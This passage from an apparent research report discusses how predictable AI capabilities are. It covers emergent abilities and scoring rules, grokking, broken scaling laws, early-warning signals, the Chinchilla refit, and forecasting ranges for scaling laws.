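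They then rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to give answers of four or five digits appeared suddenly. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that even the smallest models sometimes got answers completely right, at a rate above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

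If a scoring rule creates the jump, forecasters can predict it, provided they can measure the underlying quantity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case: a hidden score z rises with the logarithm of scale, and the benchmark records only whether z reaches a threshold. Suppose z is 40 at 10²² operations and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the threshold is 60. Models will fail the benchmark until compute reaches 10²⁴ operations, but a forecaster who could measure z on two small models could calculate that figure in advance.

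The jump can still matter. A program with 19 correct steps out of 20 may not run at all. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for many practical and policy purposes.

### Thresholds that remain under finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. They thought this explanation incomplete, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. They showed that LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer.

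Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of data and plotted their scores on 12 tests against pre-training loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. On the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score is less clear evidence, because it also improved somewhat while loss was still above 2.2. Du and colleagues respond that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the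 task.

The threshold is a bend rather than a jump, which makes forecasting easier from data beyond it. Scores before the bend are flat and contain almost no information about where it will come. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the particular data and tokenizer used, so it can't be applied directly to other models.

Snell and colleagues also found thresholds on two tests when they used a probability-based score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds evidence from training runs that differ only in their random starting point, or "seed". On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error. The average over such runs can therefore rise smoothly because a growing share of them lands in the successful cluster, even if no individual run improves smoothly. A company that trains one very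 large model sees only one result, which may fall in either cluster.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. Scoring rules therefore explain many published jumps, but not all.

### Grokking

The clearest abrupt changes come from very small models. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained networks of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of simple operations. One was division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around. They trained the network on half of the table. It got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps, but on the other half it did hardly better than chance until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

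Power and colleagues named this delayed success grokking. A forecaster at step 50,000 who looked only at accuracy on unseen entries would have expected it to stay at chance, and concluded that the network had memorised the answers and would never learn the rule.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For another operation, when the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to success by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply the wait by five to eight. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced grokking to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the size of a network's weights. They used this idea to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to remove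 it from arithmetic. For some very simple models, theorists can calculate when grokking will occur from the amount of data and other settings, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that a grokking network trained on modular addition represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle, using a handful of frequencies. They then measured the network's loss with only those frequencies kept, and its loss on the training data with them removed. Both measures changed steadily while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. The network had been building the rotation mechanism gradually, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped only when the network discarded what it had memorised. But the researchers needed a finished network to find out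 what to measure, so their method is better suited to explaining a past transition than to predicting a new one.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Individual abilities can change suddenly while the overall trend stays smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a language model learns a very large number of separate skills, each one all at once, starting with those that help most often in predicting text.

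Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed 1/k² as often as the most common one, so the second is needed a quarter as often. Each missing skill adds to the loss in proportion to how often it is needed. A model with the first 10 skills then has 5.8% of the original avoidable loss left, compared with 0.60% for 100 skills and 0.061% for 1,000. Ten times as many skills leave about a tenth of the loss, which is a power law. More generally, if a skill's frequency falls as k^(−(α+1)), the remaining loss falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned.

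Learning skill number 50 removes only about 2% of the loss that remains at that point, too little to notice on a chart. But the score on a test that requires exactly that skill jumps from 0% to 100%, while the score on a test that draws on many skills of different rarity rises gradually. This would explain why Du and colleagues found that scores jumped on some tests and rose gradually on others, even though the models were trained on the same text.

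If this picture is right, a smooth loss curve is no evidence that new abilities will arrive smoothly. Predicting when a particular ability will arrive would require knowing which skills it needs and how rare the rarest of them is in the training text, and nobody knows either of these for most abilities that people worry about.

### Broken scaling laws

Another approach is to write the break into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted a curve made of several power laws joined by smooth bends:

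y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ multiplies together one such bracket for each break, from i = 1 to n. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary scaling law with a floor. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the part of the curve above the floor consists of nearly straight segments.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | Performance, for example an error rate |
| x | The quantity that grows, such as compute or the amount of training data |
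| a | The limit that y approaches as x grows forever |
| b | The height of the curve |
| c₀ | The steepness of the first segment (zero if performance starts flat, at chance) |
| n | The number of breaks |
| dᵢ | The value of x at which break i occurs |
| cᵢ | The change in steepness at break i |
| fᵢ | The width of break i (a smaller value means a sharper break) |

The last parameter determines how much warning the data give. The next table shows how far the error has dropped below its old trend as it approaches a single break with c₁ = 1 and no floor.

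| x as a share of the break point | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Medium (f = 0.5) | Wide (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 11% | 33% |
| 80% | 1% | 22% | 44% |
| 100% | 7% | 29% | 50% |
| 200% | 50% | 55% | 67% |

A wide break is visible early in the data. A sharp break changes the error by one part in ten thousand halfway to the break point, and by 1% four fifths of the way there. With measurement noise of 2%, it would be undetectable until just before it happened.

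Caballero and colleagues trained small networks on four-digit addition with varying amounts of data. Performance began to improve much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately only if their data included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break, even though each point averaged more than 1,000 training runs. With noise-free data generated from the fitted formula, they still needed points up to about 415, practically at the break. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

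The formula does work well in milder cases. On a standard set of scaling problems, it gave the most accurate extrapolations for 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the best of the four other formulas tested. But most of these fits used data from around a break, not only from before it. The formula is also very flexible, with six adjustable constants for a curve with one break, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments the formula can fit almost any smooth curve. Its success is evidence that breaks are common in AI training, but is of little help in predicting the next one.

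### Finer scores and fine-tuned small models

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that researchers could not yet tell whether new prediction methods would make emerging abilities easier to forecast. It also noted that experts disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are.

The simplest proposed way to get a warning is to measure small models more precisely. In the 20-step example, a model with 80% accuracy per step completes 1.2% of the tasks. Measuring that rate with a standard error of one fifth of its value takes about 2,100 attempts. At 60% per step it takes about 680,000, so scoring the individual steps, where possible, takes fewer attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* explores the idea that small models' seemingly negligible scores contain useful information.

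A precise score can give warning long before a sudden transition. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the error per step, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% per step takes 100 times as much compute, and the score would improve throughout. On the exams Du and colleagues studied, however, the probability of the correct answer was flat before the threshold, so more precise measurement would have given no warning.

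Snell and colleagues proposed a warning for such cases. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models rise above chance earlier, at a higher pre-training loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the rise came. They described the turning point as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

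Here E is the pre-training loss at which performance begins to improve, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They reduced D to the small number of examples in a prompt to get a forecast for models without fine-tuning. They fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

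The next table gives the longest leads at which their forecasts succeeded. The last column converts these leads into time, using the estimate by Kwa and colleagues that training compute doubles every 6 to 10 months.

| Test | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 to 21 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 to 20 months |
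| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 to 12 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 6 to 9 months |

A year's notice would be valuable, but these figures are optimistic because they mark the earliest forecast that succeeded. On GSM8K, a slightly later forecast that used more data narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also chose four tests on which larger models were already known to succeed. Their experiment could therefore show whether the method predicted an ability too early or too late, but not how often it predicts an ability that never arrives.

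The standard for success was also fairly loose at large scales. A forecast counted as correct if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming test that every LLaMA 2 model had failed, they predicted that improvement would begin at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. They converted this to a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 at that scale would put the required size off by a factor of nearly three. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the prediction against.

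### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings of sudden transitions that don't require knowing the mechanism in detail. For example, a lake that receives more and more fertiliser may stay clear for years and then turn murky within a season. As such a system approaches its tipping point, the forces that return it to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

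If a disturbance fades as e^(−λt), the recovery rate λ falls towards zero as the system nears the tipping point. If λ falls from 1 per month to 0.1, the time needed to recover halfway grows from three weeks to seven months. Observers who can't disturb a lake or an ice sheet can look for two side effects in ordinary measurements. Successive monthly readings become more alike, with their correlation rising from 0.37 to 0.90 for the same fall in λ, and the variance grows tenfold if random shocks stay equally strong.

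Short records make these signals unreliable. Suppose a researcher compares the correlation in two periods of 50 readings each and sets an alarm to go off by mistake 5% of the time. If the recovery rate has halved between the periods, the alarm will miss the change in roughly two cases out of three. If the rate has fallen to a tenth, the alarm will catch the change about nine times out of ten, but by then the tipping point may be close. Making the alarm more sensitive would also make it go off by mistake more often.

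Some errors would remain even with long records. A single large shock can cause a sudden transition while the system still recovers quickly from small ones. Stronger shocks can raise the variance of a stable system. Recovery that has slowed may also speed up again if conditions improve.

The theory also assumes a system that stays near a stable state while its surroundings change slowly. A neural network in training does not, so AI researchers have had to look for other signals. *Emergence* (2025) cautions that emergent behaviour is extremely hard to predict even in solids and liquids, which physicists understand much better than neural networks.

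### Warning signals inside a training run

Grokking was an obvious place to start looking for early signs of a transition, since researchers can repeat it hundreds of times with little compute. A network's weights often shrink as it begins to generalise, but according to *ILDR* (2026) this usually happens during the transition or after it. Measures of the weights' complexity change only shortly before the transition.

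*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports much longer leads for a geometric measure called the commutator defect. The researchers trained 13 networks on SCAN, a dataset of simple commands to translate into actions. Twelve of the networks grokked, and the measure spiked beforehand in 11 of them. The warning came with 53% of the wait remaining at the fastest training speed and 97% remaining at the slowest. Only one network failed to grok, which is too few to give a useful false-alarm rate.

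These long leads are little help in predicting when the transition will happen. A warning period of 53% means that grokking comes at about twice the step at which the measure spiked, and one of 97% means that it comes at nearly 40 times that step. The researchers fitted a formula in which the lead is 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the total number of steps to grokking. The formula accounts for 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, but for the slowest networks, which took about 115,000 steps, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began.

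In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) criticizes earlier work for offering indicators without scoring them as forecasts. A proper test would need lead times, stated ranges, and training runs in which the ability never appears. Howe trained small language models on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would develop induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. For example, a model that has seen "A B" can predict "B" when "A" appears again. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token, and Howe used the formation of this component as the warning sign.

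The alarm came before induction in all 30 models, which differed only in their random seeds, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run. Howe used half of the models to set a range 300 steps wide, and the transition fell within it for all 15 of the others. Howe also fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new kinds of model and language, where it was right in 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 cases. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median lead of only 50 steps. Small early improvements in the ability itself did not help predict when the transition would happen.

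To measure false alarms, Howe built models that could not develop induction, either because their training text never repeated itself or because they had too few layers. None of the first 15 set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful even without induction, and there the alarm went off in all 10 models that could not develop induction. When the alarm required an early sign of the ability at the same time as the component, false alarms fell back to zero and the median lead grew to 1,900 steps.

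The fixed lead of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the training speed. Halving that speed more than doubled the gap between alarm and transition. A proportional rule, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, did better. Before a final test, Howe fixed a range for this ratio. For an alarm at step 5,000, it would put induction between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The ratio fell within the range in all five new runs.

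This is the most careful test of the idea so far, although it is a preprint by a single researcher about one ability in small models. The corrected alarm gave no false alarms in 33 models across all the experiments, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. In the grokking experiments, no method could forecast the transition on one set of arithmetic networks while keeping false alarms below 5%. Another signal at first appeared 34,200 steps before the transition, but it gave false alarms when Howe tested it on new networks.

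Howe's results favour signals based on a known mechanism, but the mechanism behind most abilities of large models is unknown. Researchers knew beforehand which component induction requires, but no one has identified the components behind abilities such as planning a cyberattack. Howe also notes that AI companies train each large model only once and have no comparable models that lack the ability, so they cannot measure false alarms. They could deliberately train smaller models that lack it, but would then have to assume that the same signal works in large ones.

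### Breaks over calendar time

Trend breaks often begin with a human decision, such as the decision to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models' test scores don't reflect a method that developers had not yet tried. Signals from inside a training run don't help either, because the relevant run has not started.

One alternative is to look for signs in the wider market. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested this approach with 2,393 forecasts of whether particular technologies would advance in a given year, covering 2005 to 2023. A simple model used four facts about each technology's past record, and a larger one added 20 indicators about the products on sale. The added indicators made the forecasts less accurate in most years, and when the larger model gave a high probability of an advance, advances happened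 less often than it predicted.

A trend break can take a long time to recognise even after it has happened. METR reported the acceleration at Anthropic about a year after it began.

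## Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones

Developers who train language models can choose how large each model is, how much text it is trained on and how often to repeat a run. They can also cover a wide range of scales. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. A forecaster who used only leading models would have to wait 12 to 19 years for their training compute to span a range that wide, at the growth rate Kwa and colleagues estimated.

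Small training runs should offer the best chance in AI of determining a curve's shape from early data. They show much of the shape of the loss curve, but not the level at which loss would stop falling, and they are much less informative about useful abilities.

### Two formulas for loss

Let N be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues used

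L = (A_N / N^(α_N/α_D) + A_D / D)^α_D

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

In both formulas, loss falls as the model and its training data grow. In Kaplan's formula, loss approaches zero, which is impossible on real text, so the formula can only describe part of the curve. In Hoffmann's, it approaches E, the irreducible loss.

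Adding a constant to a power law usually improves its forecasts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, fitted simple power laws to the early part of many published curves and tested them on the rest. On language-modelling curves, the constant reduced the typical error from 1.4% to 0.1%. On machine translation, it reduced the error from about 22% to 3%. On two other collections of language curves, it made almost no difference. These results show that many curves bend, but something other than a floor could cause the bend.

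### Why small runs barely constrain the floor

Suppose the true loss is 1.8 + 1.1·x^(−0.18), where x is compute as a multiple of the smallest run. The next table compares this curve with two others that match it exactly at x = 1 and x = 100.

| Floor | Exponent | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 10,000 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.18 | 2.90 | 2.53 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.89 |
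| 1.5 | 0.13 | 2.90 | 2.55 | 2.28 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.90 | 2.57 | 2.28 | 1.79 | 1.41 |

Over the range of the small runs, the curve with a floor of 1.5 stays within about 0.7% of the true one, and even the curve with no floor stays within 2%. The fits are this close because a smaller exponent compensates for a lower floor. But at a million times the starting compute, the forecasts range from 1.41 to 1.89.

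As with the ceiling of a logistic curve, three perfect readings would be enough. If x rises by the same factor each time, then

E = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

The denominator is the difference between successive gains, here 0.37 and 0.25, so the estimate depends on a difference of about 0.13. If the middle reading is 1% too high, the estimated floor drops from 1.8 to 1.31, and if it is 1% too low, the floor rises to 2.00. A reading 1.8% too high removes the floor.

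The effect of an error in the exponent also grows with the distance extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast of the avoidable loss (the part above the floor) is off by 2% after a tenfold increase in compute and by 7% after a thousandfold increase. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends holding back some of the pilot runs to test the fitted curve, repeating runs with different random seeds, and looking for a trend in the remaining errors, which could reveal a changing slope or floor.

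### The refit of Hoffmann's data

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and reported very precise results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce them. They recovered the losses of 245 models from the colours of the points in a published chart, to an accuracy of about 0.01, and excluded five outliers that had trained on very little data for their size. Their best fit had different constants:

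| Constant | Original | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The fivefold change in B is the least informative despite looking the largest, because B is very uncertain and a larger β largely offsets the change. The changes in E and β are each about four standard errors.

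The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that further improvements fell below the program's stopping threshold. They also rounded the constants they printed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

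The early stopping also explains the narrow intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data and seeing how much the constants vary. The program stopped early in each refit too, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that the original precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that early stopping was the cause.

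Published constants can therefore give a real example of two fits that agree on small runs but diverge at large scale. The next table shows the loss each fit implies when developers divide their compute between model size and data in the way that is optimal under that fit.

| Training compute (operations) | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 2.31 |
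| 10²³ | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Up to 10²¹ operations, the original and refitted curves differ by less than 0.5%. But a loss of 1.90 takes 10²⁴ operations on the original curve and 21 times as many on the refitted one. A loss of 1.80 takes about 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original curve and can't be reached on the refitted one with any amount of compute.

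Besiroglu and colleagues could still reject the original constants with great confidence, because the experiments also included models that were much too large or too small for their data, and the two fits give more different predictions for those models. Varying model size and the amount of data separately provided information that testing only the best model at each compute budget would not have. But the standard error of 0.03 in the floor is about a third of the avoidable loss that remains at 10²⁵ operations, and it is valid only if Hoffmann's formula is correct.

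### Other fits that match the data

A fitting program returns one curve, even when very different curves fit almost as well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) presents a method that searches the whole range of possible constants and finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits nearly as good as the best one.

The first test used ten artificial readings with 2% noise, spread over four orders of magnitude of compute. Two fits matched the readings almost equally well, differing by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, they implied a 75-fold difference in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Among fits that matched the readings to within 1% of the best fit, the predicted loss ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

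Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. They generated the readings from a power law that has no floor and whose exponent drops partway through. Extending that power law gives a true loss of about 0.045, far below the range of forecasts. In the Hoffmann-style fits, the change in exponent had appeared as the approach to a floor. Even a complete search over a formula's constants can miss the true loss if the formula is wrong.

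Real data were ambiguous too. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of 81 to 149 training runs, including Hoffmann's and the one behind Meta's Llama 3, and looked for fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute these fits implied for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible ones. But the search for extreme forecasts was not exhaustive here, so the true ranges could be wider.

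These ratios sound worse than the errors in loss behind them. On the refitted curve above, 14 times as much compute lowers the loss at 10²³ operations by only 0.08, or 4%. Individual forecasts can also turn out well. One of the four sets comes from the Delphi project's report, *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*, which tested its forecasts on seven larger runs held back for that purpose. A developer can therefore learn a lot from small runs about roughly what loss to expect, but much less about how much compute a particular loss will take.

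Researchers are still changing the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a hybrid that keeps Hoffmann's floor but, like Kaplan's formula, lets model size and data interact. When fitted to a full grid of training runs, Hoffmann's formula and the hybrid both explained more than 99% of the variation, and their errors in the most distant forecasts were similar (2.5 for Hoffmann's and 2.3 for the hybrid). When fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, Hoffmann's formula had an error of 9.8 and the hybrid 1.6. In another version of that comparison, the gap was smaller, with errors of 7.8 for Hoffmann's and 5.9 for the hybrid.

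### What went wrong with the advice on model size

The best-known error in this field concerned how to divide compute between model size and data, and had little to do with the floor. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. The gap widens as compute grows. After a thousandfold increase, Kaplan's rule gives a model 166 times larger trained on 6 times as much data, while Hoffmann's gives 32 times for both.

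Many developers followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same compute and more than four times as much data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run.

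Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error partly on the learning rate, which sets how large each update to the model is. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the final loss is best when the learning rate reaches its minimum at the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and recorded losses partway through, when the learning rate was still too high, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. This favoured small models trained for longer at small compute budgets, but the distortion faded as budgets grew, so the best model size seemed to increase faster with compute than it does.

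Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and many had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues observed a slight curve in the relationship between compute and the best loss, so a straight line fitted to small models is unreliable for predicting the loss of large ones.

Later researchers found further causes. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), focused on how Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, out of their parameter counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it makes up about half of a typical model with 50 million parameters but less than 1% of one with 65 billion. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best model size again seems to grow faster than it does. Mlodozeniec and Frei also mention studies that traced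 part of the disagreement to how researchers counted operations and tuned small models.

More runs of the same kind would only have narrowed Kaplan and colleagues' interval around the wrong exponent, without correcting these errors.

Hoffmann's advice has held up better than the constants in their formula. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which matches what their two other methods had suggested and what they used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis with various deliberate changes and found the advice robust. The floor doesn't affect the best mix of model size and data, because it adds the same amount to the loss however developers divide their compute. Data that leave the floor uncertain can therefore still be used to estimate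 that mix.

### From loss to useful abilities

Forecasters want to predict whether a large model will write working programs or answer medical questions, as well as what its loss will be. This requires a second step, from loss to task scores, which adds its own errors.

Suppose a score rises steadily from 30% to 80% as loss falls from 2.1 to 1.9. At 10²³ operations, the original fit and the refit of Hoffmann's data predict losses that differ by 0.044. Their predicted scores would then differ by 11 percentage points, even if the relationship between loss and score were known exactly.

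Early work tried to predict benchmark scores from compute. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that forecasts over a tenfold increase in compute missed the average score on a collection of hard tasks by about 6 percentage points, but missed scores on individual tasks by about 18. An average is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) inferred a few underlying abilities from the scores of existing models and used them to relate compute to performance on individual tasks.

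Other researchers have used loss as the bridge. In the best case, a task score follows

score = a·e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss on a held-out text and a, b and c are constants. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this works. They went through 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden breakthrough.

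The choice of held-out text also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Small differences in the test could matter too. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices.

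The 39% figure describes one set of tasks and models and is not a general success rate. Some of the irregular cases may just reflect a narrow range of data. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but did in another whose models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also say better methods may overcome some of these difficulties. Their result is still strong evidence against assuming, without checking, that a task will scale predictably.

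*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives a partial answer. It describes a "perplexity-capability correspondence", in which models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This helps explain why comparisons between models trained on different texts gave inconsistent results. But scores are still hard to extrapolate. On the exams where Du and colleagues found a loss threshold, someone who had only seen models with losses above it could have predicted the next model's loss perfectly and still failed to predict the improvement in scores.

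### Attaching ranges to the forecast

The usual way to put a range on a prediction is to bootstrap, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. Even when the fitting program works properly, this range is too narrow for predicting a new run. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that bootstrapping measures the uncertainty in the fitted curve, but not how far individual runs fall from it. With enough data, the range shrinks towards zero even though individual runs still vary.

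*Practical Scaling Laws* uses conformal prediction instead, which bases the range on past forecasting errors. For example, a developer could fit the curve to small runs, forecast 19 larger ones and record the errors. If the next run is of the same kind, there is a 90% chance that its error will fall between the smallest and largest of those 19. The 19 runs have to be scaled up in the same way as the run being forecast, because errors on models trained on more data are little help in predicting errors on models with more parameters. The 90% guarantee also weakens when the next run is far larger than any of the 19, and these far larger runs are usually the ones developers most want to predict.

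*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used public leaderboards to construct 95% ranges for benchmark scores, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. Most were narrow, except on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. This is a good result, but the task was easier than predicting the scores of a much larger model, because the researchers left out the model they were predicting and its close relatives but could still use models of similar size from other developers.

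Lee and colleagues took a Bayesian approach, which starts from assumptions about which curves are likely and updates them with the data. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, including some with breaks and some that temporarily got worse, and trained a neural network to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. The network then gave a probability distribution for the later points of real curves that were not in its training data.

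| Collection of curves | Typical error, network | Typical error, best single-curve formula | Calibration error, network | Calibration error, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tasks | 2.8% | 4.1% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Language tasks | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Language models from many developers | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Curves that get worse before improving | 3.4% | 4.7% | 0.08 | 0.15 |

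The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and how often the outcomes occurred, so zero is perfect. The network beat its rivals on three of the four collections, but its ranges were not necessarily reliable. Taken at face value, a score of 0.06 means a typical gap of about 25 percentage points, as if 90% ranges contained the outcome only 65% of the time. Short curves may have inflated that gap, because a single misjudgement on them affects all the later points together.

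The ranges also depend on an assumption about sudden transitions. If the visible part of an artificial curve ended in a decline, Lee and colleagues never put another break in the hidden part. They considered such breaks too hard to predict, and expected that including them would make the ranges too wide and the forecasts poor. The method therefore gives developers a range for a curve that continues without a new break, and they have to judge separately how likely a break is.

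## Choosing between curves by how well they predict new data

Forecasters who track AI progress by calendar date often have fewer than 20 data points and several curves that fit them. To choose between the curves, they need to score each one on how well it predicts new data rather than how closely it fits past data.

### Why R-squared can't identify the shape

The most familiar score is R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for:

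R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the curve. TSS is the same sum for a flat line at the average of the data. If the data rise steadily, almost any rising curve fits far better than a flat line, so its R² is close to 1. For example, an exponential matched the six early readings of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 to within about 2.5%. It accounts for 99.98% of the variation in the logarithms of the readings, but its forecast for eight years later is about 26 times too high.

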